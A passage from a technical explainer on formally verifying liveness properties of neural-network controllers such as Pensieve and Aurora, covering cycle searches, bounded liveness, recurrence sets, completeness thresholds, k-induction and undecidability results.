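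Pensieve's inputs are the last chunk's resolution, the seconds of video in the viewer's buffer, recent download times and speeds, the sizes available for the next chunk, and the number of chunks left. The original network outputs a probability for each resolution. Eliyahu and colleagues trained a version that always picks the resolution with the highest output. In an initial state, the viewer has downloaded one chunk at the default resolution (the second lowest), and the rest of the download history is zero.

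They checked two properties, each for every k from 2 to 8:

| | Conditions in every state | Choice that is not good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | At least 4 seconds in the buffer, and downloads take less than 4 seconds per chunk | The lowest resolution | Violated for every k |
| Property 2 | Only 4 seconds in the buffer, and downloads take more than 4 seconds per chunk | Any higher resolution | No violation found |

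The searches took from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8. Each violation of property 1 describes a complete video of k + 1 chunks in which Pensieve picks the lowest resolution for every chunk after the first. At k = 8, the viewer watches 32 of 36 seconds at the lowest resolution over a connection that could carry a higher one.

As with Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward causes the problem, because it penalises pauses in playback heavily but gives the network too little incentive to use spare capacity.

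The violations show that Pensieve can handle a short video badly, but not that it would stay at the lowest resolution throughout a film. In its original settings, the network takes data on the last eight downloads as input. If Eliyahu and colleagues kept this setting, the history is first full in the eighth state, so their searches cover only the start-up phase. The number of chunks left is also an input, so the network may make different decisions in a longer video even if its other inputs are the same.

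Amir and colleagues later used whiRL 2.0 to prove a version of property 2. They applied k-induction, which considers paths that start in any state, and k = 1 was enough, so each query concerned a single decision. The queries took about 20 minutes in total. They rest on several assumptions:

- the buffer holds exactly 4 seconds of video
- the last chunk had the second-lowest resolution
- all eight recorded downloads took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1

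The number of chunks left could take any value. Under these assumptions, Pensieve never picks the highest resolution. This conclusion is weaker than the property from 2021, because a controller that always picked the second-highest resolution would also satisfy it. But the proof covers videos of any length, while the earlier search stopped at nine chunks.

### A deadline changes the property

Eliyahu and colleagues write that bounded liveness is not a liveness property, because it concerns finite sequences. They add that it doesn't fit their definition of safety either, because they define a safety violation as a single bad state. Amir and colleagues call both Pensieve properties safety properties, because every download ends and so all runs are finite.

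Alpern and Schneider's definition supports the second view, since no continuation can undo a missed deadline. The requirement also fits the narrower definition if the modeller adds a step counter and a flag that records whether a good state has occurred since state l. A state is then bad if the counter has reached k and the flag is still unset.

A fixed deadline causes false alarms when the controller is slow but works. Take the overshooting controller with a gain of 1.9 instead of 2. Near zero, the next position is now −0.9x, so each swing is 10% smaller than the last. From 0.7 the run goes as follows, rounded to three places:

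| States | Positions |
|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.27, −0.243, 0.219 |
| x6 to x10 | −0.197, 0.177, −0.159, 0.143, −0.129 |
| x11 to x13 | 0.116, −0.105, 0.094 |

The first position within 0.1 of zero is the 13th, so a bounded-liveness query with l = 1 and k = 12 is SAT, even though the controller satisfies the liveness property from every allowed start. The slowest run begins at 0.65 and reaches a good state only at x14, so the query is still SAT at k = 13. At k = 14 it becomes UNSAT, which proves the property.

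Raising k removes this false alarm, but the designer can't know in advance how large k must be. With a gain of 1.99, the point needs more than 100 steps, and for the creeping and circling points the query stays SAT however large k is.

Even a SAT answer for every k would not prove a violation, because each answer can come from a different run. Suppose a point starts anywhere above 0 and below 1, doubles its position at each step, and has to reach at least 1. Every run succeeds, but the query is SAT for every k because a run that starts at 1/2^k has no good state among its first k states.

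### Leaving the counter out of the comparison

If a counter is the only reason that states don't repeat, the modeller can ignore it and compare only the other variables. This is sound if the counter never influences the other variables (including through the controller's action), never affects whether a state is good, and never stops the run. No step of the loop then depends on the counter, so the system can repeat the loop at any counter value.

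A step number that a robot writes to a log meets all three conditions, but Pensieve's counter of remaining chunks fails two of them. The network takes this count as input, so it could pick the lowest resolution with 40 chunks left and a higher one with 39. The video also ends when the counter reaches zero, so Pensieve has no infinite run.

If a controller reads a counter with no upper limit, further queries can sometimes still prove a liveness violation. For each state in the loop, the modeller fixes the other inputs, lets the counter vary, and searches for a counter value at which the network chooses a different action. If every query returns UNSAT, and the counter affects nothing else, the controller will follow the loop forever.

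Simply removing the counter from the model is riskier. whiRL 2.0 lets users remove inputs they consider irrelevant, and Amir and colleagues describe the result as an over-approximation. The missing input may then take a different value at each step of a path, so a cycle may combine decisions that the controller would never make in succession.

### Accepting a near-repeat

Another option is to report a cycle when two states are almost equal. With a tolerance of 0.05, this test detects both failures above. The creeping point's sixth position, 0.96875, is within 0.05 of its fifth, 0.9375. After 61 steps, the circling point is less than 0.02 from where it started.

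The same test also wrongly flags the working controller. With a gain of 1.9, the sixth position, about −0.197, is within 0.05 of the fourth, −0.243, but the point reaches a good state seven steps later.

A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because a working controller can still move slowly enough for its states to count as a repeat. A near-repeat is a reason to examine a run more closely, but it doesn't prove a liveness violation.

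### Sets that the system cannot leave

A proof doesn't need a repeated state if it can confine the run to a region without good states. Let R be a set of states that meets three conditions:

- R contains an initial state, or some run reaches R
- no state in R is good
- every step from a state in R leads to a state in R

A run that enters R stays there forever, so it never reaches another good state. This violates "again and again", and also "at least once" if the run reached no good state before entering R.

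For the creeping point, R can be the interval from 0 to 1, which contains the start and no position of 2 or more. If x is between 0 and 1, then (x + 1)/2 is between 0.5 and 1, so no step leaves the interval. A solver can check this by searching for an x in R whose successor lies outside R. The query covers only one step, so a neural controller's network has to be encoded only once, however long the run is.

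The third condition is stricter than necessary if the environment can give a state more than one successor. Suppose a disturbance d between 0 and 1 pushes the creeping point forward, so that x' = (x + 1)/2 + d. From 1, a push of 1 takes the point to its goal, so the interval no longer meets the third condition. But d can be 0 at every step, which keeps the point inside. For a violation, it is enough that every state in R has at least one successor in R.

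This weaker condition comes from work on programs that never terminate. Termination is a liveness property whose good event is the end of the program. In *Proving non-termination*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2008) observed that liveness researchers had looked almost exclusively for proofs of termination and neglected counterexamples. They introduced the recurrence set, a set of states that includes an initial state and in which every state has at least one transition to a state in the set. A program has an infinite run exactly when it has a recurrence set.

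The argument above proves one direction of this equivalence. For the other, the states of an infinite run form a recurrence set because each has the next one as a successor. The states of a lasso form a finite recurrence set for the same reason. According to *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* (2021), lassos are not sufficient in general, and set-based methods can also handle runs that never become periodic.

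The weaker condition is harder to check because a solver has to find a suitable successor for every state in R. *Proving Nontermination via Safety* (2014) avoids this by restricting the program's choices until the remaining program never terminates. In the example with the disturbance, the modeller would fix d at 0. Every remaining step then stays in the interval, and "the system never leaves R" is a safety property. The restriction must leave at least one possible step in every state of R, or the run would stop.

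When the model over-approximates the system, a cycle found in the model may be spurious. A set R that no step can leave is stronger evidence of a violation. The model allows every step the real system can take, so if no step in the model leaves R, no real step does either. The violation is then real as long as a real run enters R and keeps going. If staying in R instead depends on the environment's choice, the violation may still be spurious, because that choice might exist only in the model.

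### Why the circling point is harder

For the circling point, R is the circle of radius 1. It contains (1, 0) and lies outside the goal disc, and a short calculation confirms that the point can't leave it:

(0.6a − 0.8b)² + (0.8a + 0.6b)² = a² + b²

The proof is easy by hand, but it needs squared terms, and no set described by piecewise-linear constraints can replace the circle. Suppose a region with finitely many straight edges had the required properties, and let r be the distance from the origin to its nearest edge or corner. Repeated rotation carries any point at distance r arbitrarily close to every other point at that distance. The region would therefore have to extend all the way around the circle of radius r and contain nothing inside it, so its inner edge would be round, which contradicts the assumption that its edges are straight.

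The difficulty disappears if the point also drifts outwards. Suppose each step rotates the point as before and increases its distance from the origin by 10%. Let R be everything on or outside a regular octagon whose corners are at distance 1 from the origin, one of them at (1, 0). Eight linear inequalities joined by "or" describe R. Every point of R is at least 0.92 from the origin, so its successor is at least 1.01 away and lies outside the octagon. No straight-edged approximation works for the exact rotation, but one works here because the system moves away from the goal.

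### Finding such a set

A person chose the sets above, but a tool has to find them. Hosseini and colleagues give two search methods for neural controllers. The first starts with the initial states and adds their successors until no new states appear. This method would never finish for the creeping point, because every step adds a new position.

The second method starts with the whole state space and repeatedly computes where the system can be one step later. If the creeping point's state space runs from 0 to 3, all positions lie between 0.5 and 2 after one step and between 0.75 and 1.5 after two. The last interval contains no good state. Together with the run's first two positions, 0 and 0.5, it forms a set that the point can't leave, which proves the violation. The method fails for the circling point if the state space is, for example, a disc of radius 2, because the rotation maps the disc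 onto itself, so the computed set always contains the goal.

Hosseini and colleagues require the set to contain every initial state, so their method can refute "a good state eventually occurs" only if no run ever reaches a good state. It would miss a controller that fails from some starting positions and succeeds from others, even though one failing run is enough to violate the property.

They tested these searches on a safety property, that a controller keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they found a suitable set for each of four angle limits in under 12 seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, they found a set for the strictest limit in 41 seconds and ran out of time for two others. They didn't report using the method to prove that a controller never reaches its goal.

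Leike and Heizmann describe the endless run itself rather than a set of states that contains it. If a robot doubles its distance from the target at every step, three numbers specify the run: the starting distance 1, the first change 1, and the factor 2 by which the change grows at each step. A solver can search for such numbers. They prove that the search succeeds for every endless loop of a simple linear kind, provided the matrix that describes a step has only non-negative real eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain directions). This condition excludes rotations.

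The creeping point also follows a geometric series, starting at 0 with a first change of 0.5 and a factor of 0.5. However, it fails Leike and Heizmann's conditions, which require that the run could keep moving in its direction without limit. Here that movement would eventually reach the goal at 2. Their own example, a program that keeps halving a positive number, fails the printed conditions for the same reason, although they present it as a success. The interval argument works in both cases.

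The exchange format by Beyer and colleagues also uses sets as evidence. In their example of a program that loops forever, a variable y stays at 1, so the set should be "y = 1". Their printed evidence has "y = 0" instead, which would end the loop. A checker would reject it after examining a single pass through the loop.

### Tools for systems with infinitely many states

Current tools for ordinary programs routinely use these ideas. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (Rosarius, 2026) presents MoAT, which checks programs with unbounded integer variables. MoAT combines the program with a small automaton that detects violations, so that a run violates the property exactly when it visits certain marked program locations infinitely often. One component then tries to prove that no such run exists, while another searches for a reachable loop through a marked location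 that can run forever. The loop is in the program's text, and the variables may have new values on every pass, so no complete state has to repeat.

Rosarius compared MoAT with four other tools on 318 C programs and four properties, a total of 1,272 tasks. With a limit of 60 seconds per task, MoAT solved 1,222, taking about one second on average. The next best tool, MuVal, solved 1,212. One of the properties required a variable to be non-negative again and again. MoAT proved it for 107 programs, refuted it for 198 and gave no answer for 13. Rosarius also cites a 2025 extension of rlive to systems with infinitely many states. The rlive algorithm replaces one liveness check with a sequence of safety checks.

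These results don't carry over directly to learned controllers. Translating a ReLU network into such a program would turn every neuron into a branch, and Aurora's 48 neurons could give up to 2^48 combinations of branches per step. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the general problem is undecidable for neural controllers in an uncertain environment, so no tool can settle every case.

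## What does it show when no cycle is found up to a given length?

If a search for cycles returns UNSAT at bound k, no lasso with k states or fewer avoids the good states. A longer lasso may still avoid them, and so may a run that never repeats a state.

Eliyahu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about one of Aurora's properties. After finding no cycle for k up to 8, they write that the property "holds for these values of k". But a liveness property concerns infinite runs, so it can't hold for some values of k and not others. The bound k limits only the search, and the result shows only that no violating lasso has eight states or fewer. A small graph in the same paper contains a cycle that avoids the good state, which the query finds at k = 5 but not at k = 1 to 4. A search that stopped at 4 would have returned UNSAT every time, even though the system violates its requirement.

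In bounded liveness, k is part of the requirement, and UNSAT means that every run reaches a good state within its first k states. This query complements the cycle query, which can only refute the requirement that every run reaches a good state at least once, while the bounded query can only prove it. Hosseini and colleagues' lasso search accordingly returns "False" or "Unknown" but never "True", and they obtain "True" only by showing that every run reaches a good state in time.

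Often neither query establishes whether liveness holds. At k = 10, the cycle query is UNSAT and the bounded liveness query is SAT for both the overshooting controller with a gain of 1.9 and the point that creeps towards 1. Yet the overshooting controller always reaches a good state by its 14th state, while the creeping point never reaches one.

### A bound that is large enough

In a finite system, a long enough search does prove the property. Suppose a robot moves on a 10 by 10 grid and faces north, east, south or west. Its state is its cell and heading, so there are 400 states. If the cell ahead is free, the robot drives into it, and otherwise it turns right 90 degrees. It should reach the cell in the fifth row and fifth column.

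From most starting states, this robot drives to a wall, turns right and then follows the walls clockwise forever. A lap takes 36 moves and 4 turns, so the loop has 40 steps and the shortest lasso has 41 states. The robot never reaches the target from 378 of the 400 starting states, yet a search up to k = 40 would return UNSAT every time.

A search up to k = 401 can't miss such a failure, whatever rule the robot follows, because any path of 401 states contains a repeat. UNSAT at k = 401 therefore proves that the robot always reaches the target. (Even 397 would do, since four of the 400 states are good.)

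Such a bound is called a completeness threshold. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that one exists for every finite system and every property in linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating that something always or eventually happens. The smallest threshold is zero if the property holds and the length of the shortest violation otherwise, so finding it is at least as hard as checking the property. In practice, a verifier has to use a larger bound derived from the graph of states.

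### The recurrence diameter

The number of states is one threshold, but the recurrence diameter is often a lower one. This is the number of steps in the longest path that never repeats a state. Only paths that begin in an initial state matter, because a lasso has to begin in one.

The recurrence diameter r limits the search because any lasso that avoids good states can be cut off at the first state that repeats an earlier one. The states before that repeat are all different, so they form a path of at most r steps. One more step closes the loop, so the shortened lasso has at most r + 1 steps, or r + 2 states.

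For the robot that follows the walls, the longest path without repetition starts at the western wall, facing east, in any row except the northernmost. The robot crosses the row in ten states and then goes through the 40 states of the loop. The path has 50 states, so r = 49 and k = 51 is enough. This is much less than 401 but more than the 41 states of the shortest violation.

Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues, in *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking*, give the threshold as the recurrence diameter, r. By their definition of length, this is one step too short, because a single state that leads only to itself has r = 0 but a loop of one step. Clarke and colleagues include the extra step in their theorem. Kroening and colleagues also note that no smaller threshold follows from the recurrence diameter alone. If all the states form one ring and none is good, a lasso has to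 go all the way round it.

The same threshold works for "again and again". A shortest route from an initial state to a shortest loop without good states meets the loop only at the route's end, so no state repeats until the loop closes. For more complicated properties, Kroening and colleagues identify a large class whose thresholds grow in proportion to the recurrence diameter, and give examples outside it whose thresholds grow exponentially. Their general algorithm gives d + 2(r + 1) steps for "again and again", where d is the diameter, the largest number of steps that a shortest route between two states can take. The direct argument gives a lower threshold because it uses the particular form of this requirement.

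The diameter can also give a much smaller threshold. For "at least once", the general theorem of Clarke and colleagues amounts to deleting the good states and then taking the smaller of r + 1 and the sum of the diameter and the longest of the shortest routes from an initial state. Suppose five states remain and each leads directly to the other four. A path can visit all five without repetition, so r + 1 = 5, but any two states are one step apart, so the sum is only 2.

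### What it costs to reach the threshold

The recurrence diameter is hard to compute. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) note in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* that finding the longest path that doesn't repeat a state is NP-complete in the size of the graph. A solver can search for a path of k different states, but comparing every pair of states makes the formula grow with the square of k. The paper describes an encoding that grows roughly as k log k.

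The larger problem is the number of states. A system described by n true-or-false variables can have 2^n states, and its threshold can be about as large. Ten variables can give 1,024 states and a query with more than 10,000 unknowns. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so here it could be on the order of 2^10,000. A method that explores the graph directly has at most 1,024 states to visit. Clarke and colleagues describe the bounded method as doubly exponential in the number of state variables, while ordinary model checking is singly exponential.

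They still think the bounded method is useful because a small query finds a failure that is close to the start. They also report that many systems have thresholds far below the worst case.

For a system as small as the grid robot, however, it is better to run the controller once in each of the 400 states, record the successors and follow them to look for cycles than to use the bounded query. If its controller were a network with 32 hidden neurons, like the Turtlebot's, a query at k = 401 would need 400 copies of the network, with 12,800 ReLUs in total.

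### Controllers that run in floating point

Every controller on a digital computer works with finitely many numbers, so in principle the threshold argument applies to it too. But the Turtlebot's network has nine inputs, and if each is a 32-bit number, there are up to 2^288 (about 5 × 10^86) possible input states. Nobody could write down a query with that many copies of the network.

If the whole system is deterministic and has finitely many states, every run must eventually repeat one, and usually long before it has visited them all. A random map gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Suppose each of N states has one successor, drawn at random from all N. After t steps without a repeat, the chance that the next step leads to a visited state is about t/N. Added up over the run, these chances come to about t²/(2N), so a repeat becomes likely once t is near the square root of N. The average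 is about 1.25√N:

| Bits in the state | Number of states | Average steps before a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | about 82,000 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 5.4 × 10^9 |
| 288 | 5.0 × 10^86 | about 2.8 × 10^43 |

A simulation can easily run for 82,000 steps, but a query of that length is infeasible. With 288 bits of state, a simulator computing a billion steps per second would need about 10^27 years to repeat a state.

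Real controllers don't behave like random maps, because many of them pull different states towards the same place, as the creeping point's controller does. The table therefore gives no bound for a particular controller.

Rounding can also cause the failure. Suppose the overshooting controller has a gain of 1.9 and the computer stores each position to one decimal place. From 0.7 the point moves to −0.3. The next position should be 0.27, which the computer stores as 0.3, and the one after that should be −0.27, which it stores as −0.3. The point then alternates between −0.3 and 0.3 forever, in a loop that control engineers call a limit cycle. In exact arithmetic the same controller always reaches a good state, and the cycle query is UNSAT for every k.

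An UNSAT answer therefore covers only the arithmetic in the model. To find the loop, the modeller has to include the rounding in the transition relation. There are then 21 positions between −1 and 1, and 20 of them are not good, so a search up to k = 21 is complete. With 64-bit numbers, the loop disappears because rounding errors are far too small to cancel a 10% reduction at every step. But the number of positions is then too large for the threshold to be useful.

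Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise*, study how hard it is to decide whether every start in one region eventually reaches another, for systems whose next state is a continuous piecewise-linear function of the current one. If the system rounds each coordinate down to a multiple of 2^(−n) after every step, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means a program can solve it with a moderate amount of memory but may need exponential time. The program can try the starts one by one, storing only the current state and a step counter. If a run has not reached the target region by the time the counter exceeds the number of states, it must have repeated a state and will never reach the target. For a state of nine 32-bit numbers, the counter needs only about 36 bytes, but counting to 2^288 is infeasible.

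### How far the searches get

Aurora's property 4, the one that Eliyahu and colleagues say "holds" up to k = 8, shows how quickly the cost rises in practice. It concerns a link with a small buffer, the queue in which packets wait when the link is busy. A small queue can't cause long delays, so when Aurora sends too fast, the delays stay short and the surplus packets are lost. Aurora should then eventually lower its rate. A state is not good if the network's output is zero or positive and all ten observations meet these conditions:

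- the latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01
- the latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01
- the sending ratio is at least 2, which means that at least half the packets don't arrive

Eliyahu and colleagues ran the searches on a single processor thread:

| Bound k | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | No cycle | Seconds |
| 4 to 6 | No cycle | Minutes |
| 7 and 8 | No cycle | Hours |
| 9 and 10 | No answer | Stopped after 24 hours |

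Such states do exist. Property 3 forbids even one of them, and the search found a violation at k = 1, in which Aurora leaves its rate unchanged although losses are high and fluctuating. So Aurora can make this mistake once, but it can't repeat it in a loop of up to seven steps (or eight, if k counts steps). The result also excludes loops of one step, so Aurora lowers its rate if all ten observations are the same and lie within these limits.

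Checking longer cycles takes more computation because each additional state adds another copy of the network. Aurora has 48 neurons, so each copy multiplies the number of possible ReLU combinations by 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14.

The measured times grew much more slowly, because solvers discard most of these combinations. If "seconds" means between one second and one minute, and "hours" means between one hour and 24, the time rose by a factor of between 60 and 86,400 from k = 3 to k = 8, or an average factor of between 2.3 and 9.7 per additional state. Even at a factor of three, a search that takes an hour at k = 8 would take about 60 years at k = 20.

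Search time depends on more than path length. Searches up to k = 10 took only seconds for property 1, which requires Aurora to eventually change its rate in excellent conditions. That property fixes the sending ratio at exactly 1, while property 4 allows any value from 2 upwards. Narrow input ranges probably determine the sign of many neurons' inputs in advance, which leaves the solver fewer cases to check.

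Better methods have extended the reach of such searches. Hosseini and colleagues compared three of them on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. They asked whether the lander's tilt is below a limit of 6, 9 or 18 degrees exactly t steps after the start. This isn't a search for cycles, but it also requires reasoning about many decisions in a row. The table gives the range of times in seconds over the three limits:

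| Steps t | RNSVerify (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | Hosseini and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | no answer | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

RNSVerify converts the recurrent network into a much larger feedforward network, and it gave no answer within 10,000 seconds for six or more steps. The 2023 method writes the recurrent network's constraints directly. The 2025 method also computes bounds first, which removes many of the ReLU choices. Hosseini and colleagues describe the 2025 method's gain over the 2023 method as about tenfold at larger numbers of steps, but their figures show a gain of about fourfold at ten steps.

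Running times still grow exponentially with the number of steps. Between five and ten steps, each additional step multiplied the newest method's time by about 1.5 to 1.6. At that rate, the method would reach the 10,000-second limit after 16 to 18 steps. This is a clear improvement over five steps, but far too few to reach a threshold that depends on the number of floating-point states.

### Why there is no general stopping point

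Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with exact real numbers, no program can always correctly determine whether a given piecewise-linear neural system satisfies a given requirement in linear temporal logic, even with unlimited computing time. The proof is in the full version of their paper and needs only the "at least once" requirement.

The proof relies on Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer with unlimited memory. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop. A recurrent network that calculates with exact numbers can simulate any Turing machine, because a single neuron can store a text of any length. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. To append a digit c to a stored number h, the neuron computes 10h + c, so reading 3, 1 and 4 gives 3, then 31, then 314. Larger alphabets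 work the same way with a larger base.

Hosseini and colleagues then describe a system with almost no environment. The controller observes the state exactly, and its action becomes the next state. A state is good if the first number in the action exceeds a constant c between 0 and 1. They cite a theorem by Chen and colleagues for the claim that no program can always decide whether such a system ever reaches a good state.

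This short proof has a gap because Hosseini and colleagues assume piecewise-linear systems, while the networks that Chen and colleagues study convert their outputs into probabilities with softmax, which isn't piecewise linear. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this step. Bazille and colleagues report that their question about regions is already undecidable for continuous piecewise-linear functions of two variables without rounding. A ReLU network can compute any such function exactly, so the problem is undecidable even for controllers without memory. Hosseini and colleagues mention an earlier proof for that case but point out an error in it. The proof involves building a function with a sudden jump from ReLUs, but combining continuous functions in this way can only give another continuous function.

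Undecidability also means there is no general method for calculating when to stop searching. Hosseini and colleagues prove that every question about a fixed number of steps is decidable for piecewise-linear systems. If a program could calculate, for any controller, a number of steps after which a bounded check always settles the liveness property, running that check would decide every case, which is impossible.

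The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular controller works. For the overshooting controller with a gain of 1.9, a single bounded-liveness query at k = 14 is enough. A program can also settle many cases and return "unknown" for the rest. The theorem doesn't apply to controllers that store their states in a fixed number of bits, because the proofs need numbers of unlimited precision. For those controllers the question is decidable, but checking every state would take far too long.

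## How can it be proved that no such cycle exists?

A search for cycles proves a liveness property only if it covers every length up to a completeness threshold, which is infeasible for a controller with real-valued inputs. A verifier can instead search for a sequence of k consecutive states that includes no good state. If no such sequence exists, no cycle of any length can avoid the good states. When the necessary k is too large to check, a proof can use a function of the state that decreases at every step until the system reaches a good state.

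### Stretches of k states that start anywhere

The new query has two conditions:

- T(xi, xi+1) for every i from 1 to k − 1
- not G(xi) for every i from 1 to k

Unlike the cycle query, it allows x1 to be any state, reachable or not, and doesn't require the path to return to an earlier state. This is a form of k-induction, which Amir and colleagues added to the search for cycles in whiRL 2.0.

If the answer is UNSAT, any k consecutive states of a run include at least one good state, because they satisfy the first condition and so can't all satisfy the second. Every run therefore reaches a good state within its first k states, and afterwards good states are never more than k steps apart. This proves both "at least once" and "again and again". It rules out cycles of any length that contain no good states, because a system could repeat such a cycle until it had passed through k states. It also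 rules out runs that avoid good states without ever repeating a state.

For the overshooting controller with a gain of 1.9, the cycle query is UNSAT at every bound and proves nothing, but the new query becomes UNSAT at k = 17. One of the slowest runs starts at 0.52, where the controller is just short of its limit. Each step reduces the distance from zero by 10%, so the 16th position is still 0.107 away and the 17th is 0.096 away. Runs that start further out don't take longer, because their first step brings them within 0.474 of zero. The bounded-liveness query needed k = 14 for this controller, but it covered only starts between 0.65 and 0.75.

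A SAT answer doesn't refute the property, because the controller may need more than k steps to reach a good state, or the path may start in a state that no run reaches. whiRL 2.0 therefore runs two queries for each k, one to find a violation and one to prove the property, and raises k until one of them succeeds.

In k-induction for safety properties, verifiers often add the condition that all k states are different. Adding it for liveness would be a mistake, because a system stuck in a loop repeats its states. With a gain of 2, the overshooting controller never passes through more than three different non-good positions in a row, so the query with this condition would be UNSAT at k = 4 even though the controller can alternate between −0.3 and 0.3 forever.

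### Cycles that no run can reach

Suppose the controller has a gain of 2 and the point starts between 0.95 and 1. The first step moves it by −1, to a good state between −0.05 and 0. Each later step moves it from x to −x, so it stays within 0.05 of zero and the controller satisfies both liveness requirements.

But k-induction fails at every k, because the solver may start the path at −0.3 and alternate between −0.3 and 0.3, even though no run from an allowed start reaches either value.

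An invariant can exclude such paths. Eliyahu and colleagues, who left this technique to future work, define an invariant as a condition that holds in every initial state and continues to hold after every transition. Here, "x is at least 0.95, or x is within 0.05 of zero" is an invariant. A solver can confirm this with two small queries, one for an initial state that breaks the condition and one for a single step from a state that meets it to a state that doesn't.

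The modeller then requires every state in the k-induction query to satisfy the invariant. The only non-good positions left are those from 0.95 to 1, and each leads directly to a good one, so the query is UNSAT at k = 2.

Finding the invariant is often the hard part. whiRL 2.0 offers templates, which are conditions with a number left open, and finds the number by binary search. In the example, the template could be "x is at least 0.95, or x is within c of zero". Any c that is at least 0.05 and less than 0.1 works. A smaller c fails because the first step may leave the set, and a c of 0.1 or more fails because it allows non-good positions that alternate.

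Amir and colleagues demonstrate the search on Aurora's property 3, which requires the controller to lower its rate whenever at least half the packets are lost and delays are short. The property is false, so they look for a level of loss above which Aurora always lowers its rate. The verifier first finds a violation between sending ratios of 2 and M, the highest ratio the user wants to consider. It then checks only the upper half of that range, and keeps halving the interval that must contain the boundary. This gives the designer a weaker but true statement about when the controller lowers its rate.

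### Does a large enough k always exist?

For many systems it does, provided the property is true from every state. Three conditions are enough:

- The state space is closed and bounded. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.
- The transition relation is closed. If a sequence of allowed steps converges, its limit is also an allowed step.
- The good set is open within the state space. Every state sufficiently close to a good state is then good too.

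If these conditions hold and every run from every state eventually reaches a good state, then some fixed k works for all of them.

To see why, suppose no k works. For each k there is then a path of k non-good states. Consider the first states of all these paths. They lie in a closed and bounded set, so some infinite selection of the paths has first states that converge to a limit y1. The second states of the selected paths lie in the same set, so a further selection makes them converge to some y2, and so on for the third and later states. (Each selection leaves out the few paths that are too short.)

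Each limit is non-good, because the set of good states is open and so its complement is closed. Each step from yi to yi+1 is allowed, because it is a limit of allowed steps. So y1, y2, y3, ... is an infinite run without a good state, which contradicts the assumption that every run reaches one.

If the good set is not open, there may be no k large enough for the proof, even when every run reaches a good state. For example, let a point in the interval from 0 to 1 move to x' = min(1, 2x), and let only 0 and 1 be good. A point at 0 is already good, and any other point doubles until it reaches 1. But a run that starts at 1/2^k has k non-good states, from 1/2^k to 1/2, so the query is SAT for every k. The starting points of these runs converge to 0, which is good although its neighbours are not. If every position below 0.01 is also good, the longest non-good path has seven states and k = 8 is enough,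 even though the good set is still not open at 1.

Most of the properties in earlier sections fit the theorem or come close. Aurora's non-good states form closed sets, because inequalities such as "output at most 0" include their boundary, though the user has to put an upper limit on each input. The docking spacecraft's goal is a square that includes its edges, so it isn't open, but proving that the craft gets strictly inside the square is enough.

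The Turtlebot needs more care because it takes the action with the highest output. When two outputs are equal, the choice can jump from one action to the other, so the transition relation may not be closed. A modeller can fix this by allowing either action in a tie, but the check may then report a spurious failure that occurs only in exact ties.

The same proof works for runs from a restricted set of initial states if that set is also closed. Then, if every run reaches a good state at least once, a bounded-liveness query succeeds at some k. In the earlier example, a point started strictly between 0 and 1 and doubled its position at each step. No such k existed because the set of starting positions was not closed.

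Under these conditions, a property that is true from every state has a finite proof, and raising k will eventually find it. But a property can be false even though no cycle violates it. The circling point, for example, avoids the goal forever without repeating a position, so the search for a cycle and the attempt at a proof would both continue forever. This fits the result that no program can settle every case.

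The theorem also doesn't give the value of k. With a gain of 1.9 the overshooting controller needs k = 17, but with a gain of 1.99 it needs k = 162.

### Two proofs about Aurora

Amir and colleagues used k-induction to prove two liveness properties of Aurora. The first, as they describe it, requires Aurora to eventually raise its sending rate when network conditions are excellent, and they proved it with k = 2 in seconds. The second requires Aurora to eventually lower its rate when many packets are lost, and the proof needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

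The proof about packet loss settles property 4, which Eliyahu and colleagues' search for cycles left open when it ran out of time after k = 8. Since every state of Aurora is initial, the k-induction query is their cycle query without the equality that closes the loop. Dropping the equality makes the query easier to satisfy, so an UNSAT answer is a stronger result. An UNSAT answer at k = 5 rules out cycles of every length. It doesn't show that the rate falls overall, because a controller that raised its rate four times and then lowered it slightly would also pass.

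The other proof seems to contradict the earlier paper, in which Eliyahu and colleagues found a cycle that violates the requirement to raise the rate. The system can follow that cycle for any number of steps, so the k-induction query for the same network and property would be SAT at every k.

The two papers may be about different properties. Eliyahu and colleagues word property 1 as the network "should not get stuck at its current rate", and property 2 as it "should not constantly maintain or decrease its sending rate". Eliyahu and colleagues refuted only property 2. The most likely explanation is that Amir and colleagues proved property 1 and described it loosely, but this is a conjecture.

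The slides of their talk offer some support for it. An early slide gives Aurora's liveness requirement in excellent conditions simply as "eventual increase". A later one lists "eventual change" as property 1 and "eventual increase" as property 2. It shows k = 2 beside property 2 and k = 1 beside property 3, the bounds at which Eliyahu and colleagues found violations of them. Another slide explicitly marks property 3 as violated, so the k = 2 beside property 2 probably marks a violation rather than a proof.

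Amir and colleagues may also have used a differently trained network, for which property 2 is true. Their published code, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), includes the original experiments, so readers can check which property the query tests. It tests property 1 if it requires an output of exactly 0 in every state, and property 2 if it requires an output of at most 0.

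For property 1, UNSAT at k = 2 means only that Aurora never outputs exactly zero twice in a row in excellent conditions. A controller that lowered its rate at every step would pass this check, even though that is the fault Eliyahu and colleagues found.

### Training a spacecraft controller so that a proof succeeds

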